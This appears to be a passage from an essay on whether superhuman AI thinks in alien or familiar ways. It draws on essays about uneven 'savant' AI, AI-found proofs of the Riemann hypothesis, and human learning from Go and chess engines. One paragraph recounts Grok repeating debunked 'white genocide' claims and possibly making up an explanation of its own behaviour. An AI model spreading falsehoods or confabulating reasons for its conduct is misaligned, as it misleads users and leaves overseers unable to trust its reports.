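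AI may therefore never go through a stage at which its abilities resemble a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this point from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far above humans in some respects and below them in others. Schneider warns that people who expect human-like AI to signal that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

If all minds stood on one line, an image-recognition program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us. Without that assumption, the mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. Researchers can cause such mistakes by altering a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see,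 although critics have taken the mistakes as proof that such programs never learned what the objects were. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that we lack general intelligence.

Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer that they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that errors prove little on their own. A system that failed at hundreds of unrelated everyday tasks would be much less capable than its best scores suggested. A single blind spot is reason enough to keep even a highly intelligent system out of a cockpit.

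Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper supports the view that AI will be uneven, but only partly supports the view that its abilities will be familiar. They distinguish between acting as we do and using the same mental processes to do it, and they don't expect AI to use the same processes. They write that strange intelligences "rely on methods alien to our cognition". Sotala instead expects AI to use enlarged versions of roughly human-like representations. Either kind of system could be as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict.

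The unevenness may also shrink. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that if a system can't do some job, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next system on the recordings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply in effect that a machine built so differently from us will probably always have some weaknesses. But a machine can be uneven and still be better than people at everything. A machine that was a thousand times better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at comforting a child would be very uneven, but this would do little to help people compete with it.

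### Three milder kinds of AI

Conitzer's ant memoirs describe life beneath a vastly superior mind. He suggests several alternatives that alignment researchers might be thinking of, and three of them resemble the machines in this section.

Conitzer calls the first "not much further to go". The AI would be smarter than us at everything, but not by much. It would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could barely manage in one after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer considers two reasons to expect this. One is that human intelligence may already be close to a peak, which he finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. The other is that language and culture may let people keep extending their understanding. He finds that more plausible, but it depends on the universality thesis, which he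 doubts.

An AI with "special abilities" would be vastly better than people in some ways and worse in others. It might be able to release an organism that killed everyone, yet be unable to develop a new scientific theory or even keep itself running for a year. Conitzer thinks this is more realistic than the first possibility. Such an AI could also arise before anyone knew how to build a true superintelligence, so he thinks it makes sense to work on preventing it, even with methods that would fail against a superintelligence.

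In "shallow imitation", the AI copies people extremely well without understanding much. It makes odd mistakes that give it away, but its speed and scale make it dangerous. The harm might come suddenly, or gradually as the AI damages something society depends on. Conitzer doubts that this scenario is really separate from special abilities, and suggests that the two lie on a spectrum from superior narrow skills to broad skills like our own. He also supposes that an imitator might never make a true conceptual breakthrough. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not, which makes it harder to call them shallow, though this doesn't settle whether the proofs needed new concepts.

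The last two possibilities show that a mundane machine could still be dangerous. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes a similar point with the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered but overthrew empires with modest advantages in technology and planning.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to expect continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they oppose treating AI as a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a more capable AI affects society only after a long chain of events. Companies have to build products, customers have to learn to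 use them, and laws and habits have to change. Many of the limits on AI's power therefore lie outside the AI, and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Their most recent statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, uses medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues then ask whether the trials themselves could be made faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace set mostly by people and organisations.

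They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Sotala's review of expertise suggests that feedback might explain the gap. Human weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they soon learn when they are wrong, while parole officers and intelligence analysts often never find out. If machines also need feedback to learn, some of their unevenness has the same ordinary cause as ours, and it might shrink wherever someone finds a way to check the answers.

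In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 conference talk, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and machines working together. The Michigan contest, in which human involvement made the results worse, suggests that this partnership won't help with every task.

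Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about society, and it could be true even if machines think in strange ways. For example, a drug that an AI designed by an incomprehensible method would still have to go through trials.

In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman sympathises with their argument but objects to the word "normal", which he says suggests that AI behaves in ways we can understand, as earlier technologies did. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on almost any subject with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why, Grok replied that its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company sends along with each user's question, told it to accept those claims. An engineer may have written a careless instruction, or Grok may have made up a plausible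 explanation. Zuckerman, who learned to program more than forty years ago, says that programmers used to expect mistakes to be their own, because the computer did exactly what it was told.

If the careless engineer was to blame, the cause was mundane. It is stranger that an outsider couldn't confirm this, because the AI's explanation of its own behavior might have been made up. This makes AI harder to understand than a power station, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict slow adoption, and hospitals have good reason to be slow to rely on a system that nobody can fully explain.

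### Ordinary parts and an unpredictable whole

Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar abilities in larger amounts, but they don't think this tells them roughly what is coming. They write in their guide that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable", and they argue that the social effects of cars and social media came from complicated interactions between the technology and its users, so nobody could have predicted them from the technology alone. The same is already happening with AI. Chatbots that write fluently, agree with their users and are available all night have led to AI companions and to cases of what people call "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers. Many people confidently predicted that AI would manipulate elections, but as of 2025 that had not happened.

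Combining enlarged abilities could have equally surprising effects within AI itself. Speed, memory, breadth of reading, copying and parallel work can be combined in 26 different groups of two or more, with each ability present in any amount. Some combinations have no human precedent, such as a city of a million people who all have the same memories and can pass on a new skill in seconds. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear what a society of such systems would look like. They suggest it could be a single collective that shares everything, a market of extremely varied specialists, or a simulated world whose inhabitants can restore themselves from backups and hardly fear death.

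Steam obeys the same physics as water, but someone who had only ever seen cold water would not have predicted the steam engine. Similarly, those who attribute AI's superhuman abilities to its equipment can argue that the underlying principles are familiar. People could probably explain most of these surprises afterwards, but that does not mean they could have predicted them.

Conitzer describes a case in which even the explanation might fail. An AI that was not superintelligent might be a good enough engineer to build one that was. It could do this using only skills that human engineers have, and the result could still be a mind as far above us as we are above ants. He thinks the AI that built it would probably understand no better than we do how the world looked to its creation.

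## Do results beyond human reach need new concepts? The evidence from mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. The solutions are good evidence about machine ideas because a proof has to set out every step, so people can search it for concepts they didn't already have. Experts have got furthest in analysing the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then arguably the biggest open question in mathematics.

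### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Both versions concern the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about one in thirteen of those up to a million. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the two hypotheses limit the error in that estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Leonhard Euler had already shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for each prime p. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied the values of s at which it equals zero.

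Each zero, apart from some harmless ones at negative even numbers, adds a wave to the error in the estimate. If the zero has real part β, the height of the wave grows roughly like x^β, so a larger real part means a larger error. These zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and they lie symmetrically on either side of 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis says that their real parts are all exactly 1/2, which would make the error as small as it can be. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that no real part exceeds some fixed number below 1. Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

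Suppose the limit is 31/32, a figure that appears in later work. There are about 4 × 10^996 primes up to 10^1000. The full hypothesis limits the error to around 10^500. The weaker one limits it to around 10^969, which is far larger but still less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the number of primes. That helps explain why Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

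OpenAI announced the proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine, this one introduced none and relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn is well placed to judge because he, Radziwiłł and others developed techniques the proof uses, as Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* also reports.

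The proof was therefore surprising in detail. Number theorists already knew the ideas in it and didn't foresee how they would connect, but they could follow the result within about two weeks. A connection between old ideas is sometimes a new concept, though. Algebra and geometry were ancient when Descartes joined them with coordinates, and students now learn coordinates as an idea in their own right. Mathematicians may come to see OpenAI's connections in the same way, but those new concepts would still be learnable, because people have already started to learn them.

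### A proof that arrived as computer code

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes divide into groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

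Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example from the history of this problem. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one that nobody deliberately chose. An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis didn't exclude that point. If the assigned value had been zero, that point alone would have made the statement false. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes s = 1.

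Alpöge's proof uses the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted before he started. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In one of these efforts, described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and results without finding an error, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

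This establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but people have to look at how the proof works to find out whether it contains a new concept.

### Stepanov's repeated zeros and Claude's chain

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary proof of part of an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. This relative concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in a number system that counts up to a prime p and then starts again from zero, like the hours on a clock. The number of solutions must be within twice the square root of p of p itself, so if p is 10,007, it must be within about 200 of 10,007. A similar square root appears in the Riemann hypothesis. André Weil had proved the result in the early 1940s using much deeper methods.

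Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. For instance, x²(x − 1)² has zeros at 0 and 1, each counted twice. No polynomial can have more zeros than its degree (its highest power of x), even counting repeats, so if the degree is D and every solution counts M times, there can be at most D/M solutions. For a polynomial of degree 102,000, having each solution count ten times lowers the limit from 102,000 solutions to 10,200.

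Mathematicians check whether a zero is repeated by taking the derivative, which measures how fast the polynomial is changing at that point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the derivative, because a number like 7 doesn't change. Using Stepanov's method on the original Riemann hypothesis therefore required a substitute for repeated zeros.

Alpöge started from a simplified version of the problem that contained two quite different ideas. He calls one of them "new and shocking" and says it gave a very simple proof of one of the most celebrated results related to Riemann's. He set out to combine the two ideas and guided the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem, where he and Claude found their substitute in a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn a highly symmetric function on one space into a symmetric function on another. The simplest theta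 function is a sum over the square numbers. Each lift in the chain starts from the output of the previous one and partly serves the purpose of a repeated zero.

The proof has to estimate a sum over the primes and their powers up to some number X, and Claude proposed making the chain about √X lifts long, or about a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but he also wrote, "And yet, what else could it be?" He had not predicted the length, but it seemed inevitable once he saw it, which is a common response to ideas that are surprising in detail.

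Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains how the chain limits the error in the primes. The proof bounds the same quantity from above and below. In simplified form, the lower bound is A − E and the upper bound is A − mR + E, where A is the main part of the quantity, m is the number of lifts in the chain, R is how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value, and E is the remaining error terms. The lower bound can't be above the upper one, so mR is at most 2E, and R is at most 2E/m. A longer chain therefore gives a tighter limit, just as more repeats did for Stepanov. In Liu's version, m is √x rounded up to a power of two, so it is 1,024 when x is a million.

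This limits only how far the count can rise above its expected value, but that is enough to rule out a zero with a real part above 1/2, because such a zero would make the count swing too far in both directions. The zeros lie symmetrically around 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

### A new idea made from old mathematics

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. This is consistent with Alpöge calling one idea in a toy version of the problem "new and shocking", because an idea can be shocking without requiring anyone to invent a new subject.

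Most of the evidence so far supports the judgement. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, lists the main tools as theta lifts, Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, and bounds on Galois cohomology of a kind that comes from Iwasawa theory. Number theorists already had all of these. Liu's written proof relies only on results from the existing literature and those it proves itself. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had expected the problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unlinked areas, and the proof seems closer to the second.

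Every definition in Alpöge's Lean code ultimately comes down to terms in Mathlib, which people wrote, so the code shows that people can state everything the proof uses. It doesn't show that they already had the idea. Mathematicians can define almost every modern concept in terms of sets, but many of those concepts were still new when somebody thought of them. The code also doesn't show that the full definition is short enough for anyone to take in.

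We also can't yet be sure that the proof contains no new concept. A few days after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Perhaps mathematicians will find that the chain of lifts works because of some general way to treat whole numbers as if they had derivatives. In that case, the proof would already contain a new concept that no one had named.

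### Zador's map of five proofs

Zador kept hearing that proofs found with AI span more areas of mathematics than human proofs do, so he tried to measure this. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then took five proofs in Lean and assigned each file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. People working with AI had found two of the proofs, those of the Riemann hypothesis and a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Humans had found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

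He measured breadth in two ways. The first is the effective number of fields. A proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields scores 4, while one with nine-tenths of its steps in one field and the rest in another scores between 1 and 2. For the second, he counted a link wherever one step uses another, and took the share of links that join different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of links.

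Zador compares this to the way Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He describes a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and thinks an AI that has read the literature of every field can search more of the tree than any person. The comparison is helpful if the search is understood to be selective. Aaronson's discussion of Gödel's letter showed that blind search is hopeless even for a proof of 1,000 symbols. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which they estimate at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. To find proofs with so little computing, the search must have been well directed.

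The map is weak evidence. Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from differences between the problems, and Zador says he is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically. For two of the five proofs, he sorted the steps more roughly, using only file names. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which maps the same code with a different automatic method, found that its sorting matched a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. Some of the breadth could also come from steps the proof doesn't need, since Alpöge thinks most of his original argument will prove unnecessary.

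Zador's method also could not have found a new concept. It assigned every file to one of 35 existing fields, so code from an entirely new subject would have been placed in the field with the most similar vocabulary. The map shows how widely the proof draws on known mathematics, assuming the proof contains nothing else.

### Two weeks of making sense of it

Reading the original code at one line per second, without sleep, would take about 200 days. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof's true length in ordinary language as 60,000 pages. The 250,000 pages cited in news reports was a joke. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted to making the document as long as possible because he finds big numbers funny, so neither page count is much evidence of how complicated the ideas are.

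On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which the one-line-a-second reader could finish in a day. It passed the same kinds of check. They also released a more readable edition of 300,000 lines, about four times as long. As with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's zip file, the shorter version is harder to understand.

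Mathematicians were meanwhile trying to write the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with several AI models, that explains the proof for the zeta function alone. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can learn the structure of the argument from it, but they have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

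Liu's later account, which is about 700 pages long, fills these gaps. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement, proves the generalised hypothesis without referring to the Lean code, and thanks a colleague for spotting an error. Liu used AI models for drafting, reasoning and checking, so the text's existence doesn't prove that any one person understands all of it, but a specialist can read it from beginning to end.

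*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one arithmetic bound. The day before, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak on the subject, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

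*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) adapts the method to number systems larger than the ordinary fractions, using three theorems that people had already published. It appeared on 29 November, the same day that Liu published a different proof of a closely related result, and nine days after Alpöge's release. A method that others can adapt this quickly is unlikely to be beyond human understanding, although AI's part in the work makes it hard to tell how much of the understanding is human.

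### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that proofs like this one don't give people what they want from mathematics. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share a proof, and anyone with enough training could in principle work through it alone and see why the theorem held. Someone who relies on a computer check knows the theorem is true only in the way that someone who trusts an expert does. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be shareable and intelligible and give people insight.

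They are right that a certificate is different from an explanation, and Buzzard, a Lean enthusiast, makes the same point. But their objection is about a proof at a particular time, and it applies much less to the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have already explained. Many human proofs would also fail their test at first. Fukui recalls that mathematicians announced a complete classification of the finite simple groups in 1983 but later found a gap, which they filled in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. About a hundred authors had spread the original proof over hundreds of articles, and no referee ever read it all. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing detailed explanations.

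Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Mathematicians can close this gap after they have the proof, and three of them proposed a large public collaboration to do so within days. Tao, quoted by McBurnett, also wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

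Fukui also claims that a method can be applied to new problems only after people understand it. The rapid extensions make this doubtful, because Axiom Math develops AI for mathematics and Liu also worked with AI models. If machines can apply a method to new problems by themselves, mathematics could keep advancing while people fall further behind, and De Toffoli and Duede's complaint would become more serious.

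Even then, mathematicians might only lack time. If a new 700-page proof arrived every day, the profession couldn't absorb them all, even if a specialist could follow each one in a few months. The proofs would resemble the work of a machine that does a century of ordinary research in a year. The stronger claim, that machine ideas are beyond human understanding, would require proofs that good mathematicians still couldn't use or explain after many years of trying, so a two-week-old proof can't yet support it.

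### A surprising answer is not a surprising way of thinking

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' version of move 37, a famous Go move that a program played and experts had not expected. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, so the surprise was in the argument and in who found it.

In other cases an ordinary method produces a surprising answer. Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others, and for nearly two centuries nobody found an exception. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can check.

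The search disproved Euler's conjecture about fifth powers by a familiar method, trying combinations of numbers until one worked. An AI could also confirm something everyone believed with an argument that nobody could follow. People therefore have to study a machine's argument to judge how strange its thinking is, and a list of astonishing results isn't enough.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

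A sceptic might still say that AI has succeeded in mathematics because it is good at searching for counterexamples like the one to Euler's conjecture. A machine that was good only at such searches could disprove many conjectures without any interesting idea about why theorems are true.

Finding counterexamples doesn't explain most of the model's success in OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which settle a claim for every case. But this count is weak evidence about whether the results needed new concepts, because a general proof can be a routine combination of known results and a counterexample can take great ingenuity to build.

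The successes are also a biased sample. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, and Leech and colleagues report that it produced results on 372 of them, of which 63% were full solutions. If the model is much better at combining known ideas than at inventing new ones, it would have solved the problems that needed only known ideas and left the others. The lack of new concepts in the proofs that experts have examined would then reflect which problems the model could solve. Some of the more than 3,600 remaining problems may need new ideas, but mathematicians can't easily say which, since many of them would have expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new ideas too.

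## Can people learn what a stronger machine knows? The evidence from Go and chess

Mathematicians have had only a few weeks to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Go players have had superhuman programs for ten years and chess players for almost thirty, so board games give a much longer record of what people can learn from a stronger machine.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones don't move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Whoever encloses more of the board wins.

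### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which Go tradition strongly discouraged so early in a game. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply and went on to lose the game (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

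AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. It based this estimate on a neural network that had learned from expert games which moves people tend to choose. But the program also looked ahead, using a second network to estimate who would win from the positions it reached, and these calculations favoured the move.

Professionals soon rated the move much more highly. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching" and calls it a moment of inspiration. Lee had assumed that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

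Experts did not predict move 37, but they came to see that it was good, and they needed no new concepts to follow the rest of the game. The figure of one in 10,000 measures how rarely people would play the move, not how hard it is to understand. Lee won the fourth game with his own move 78, and DeepMind's statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, gives that move the same odds.

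### Professional play since AlphaGo

If people could learn from AlphaGo and its successors, human play should have improved once players could study with them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for this improvement in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move with KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, which chose its own best move in the same position and estimated how often each of the two moves would lead to a win. If KataGo estimates that its own move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 100 − (55 − 52), or 97.

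Average scores barely changed for 66 years. They rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. For each game, they found the first move that made its sequence different from all earlier games in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 20 scored 40. Novelty had been gradually falling as the number of recorded games grew, but it jumped when the programs arrived.

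Novel moves also improved. Before the programs appeared, they were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

Professionals seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorising what the programs do. To test for memorisation, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet play between moves 21 and 50 also got better. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

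The size of the benefit is disputed. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, thinks the same data show that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). One reason for caution is that KataGo learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, so an advantage it could turn into a win may be too small for a human to keep. Players also learn from the same program that is used to score them, so those who learn to play like KataGo will score higher even where it is wrong.

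A natural experiment gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Korean players who had no access to the new software while serving in the army. They did not improve significantly, but players with access did. The review also reports a study in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

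### How foreign were the machines' ideas?

Go programs changed human play less than many professionals expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measured how much the mix of first and second moves changed from one period to the next in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The rate of change spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Moves three to five show a similar pattern. The programs started no new families of openings, whereas human players had transformed the opening in the early twentieth century.

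Go players had been moving towards the style of programs like AlphaGo long before they had such programs to copy. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which a program of this type analysed human games from the past 300 years. The players' moves matched the program's choices more often in more recent games, and agreement rose steeply once such programs became public in 2017.

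Beheim suggests that players of the feudal era would have found AlphaGo's play a "totally alien game", but that it was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016. Modern professionals have the same kind of brain as feudal players but had learned the intervening ideas from teachers, books and each other, so people could learn much of what would have looked alien in 1700.

People have still not caught up with the machines. Beheim notes that no human has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A player rated 1,285 points lower than an opponent can expect to win about one game in 1,600, according to the Elo formula 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings.

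In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin practises with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match its recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%. He lost the first game and said that KataGo's third move had wrecked everything he had prepared. He then won the series, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats as a historic first. A decade of study had enabled the best human to beat a machine playing under these limits, but he still needed a two-stone handicap.

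Some of the remaining gap is calculation, which no lesson can pass on. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players when it doesn't look ahead. When it searches 4,096 positions before each move, it is much stronger than any human. But calculation can't explain the whole gap, because European experts do look ahead, and a program that matches them without doing so must be better than they are at judging a position before any calculation. That judgment may contain ideas that people could learn.

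### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another player, human or machine, to help it solve a task.

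Each layer of AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The layer that Schut and colleagues studied most closely produces 16,384 of them. The researchers represent a concept as a direction, another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

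To find a direction without knowing what it stands for, they used AlphaZero's own choices. When the program looks ahead, it compares many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, so they look for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers for the preferred continuation after t moves, and z⁻ₜ is its list for a rejected one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may fit, and they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to make most entries zero.

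Suppose a network represented each position with only two numbers. The preferred continuation goes from (5, 2) to (6, 1), and the rejected one goes from (3, 2) to (2, 4). The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it picks out the first number, which is higher in the preferred continuation at both steps. The direction (0, 1) picks out the second number and fails at the second step, because 1 is less than 4.

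This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
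- **Novelty.** They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but doesn't reveal who got which score. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first worked on puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally worked on new puzzles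 based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

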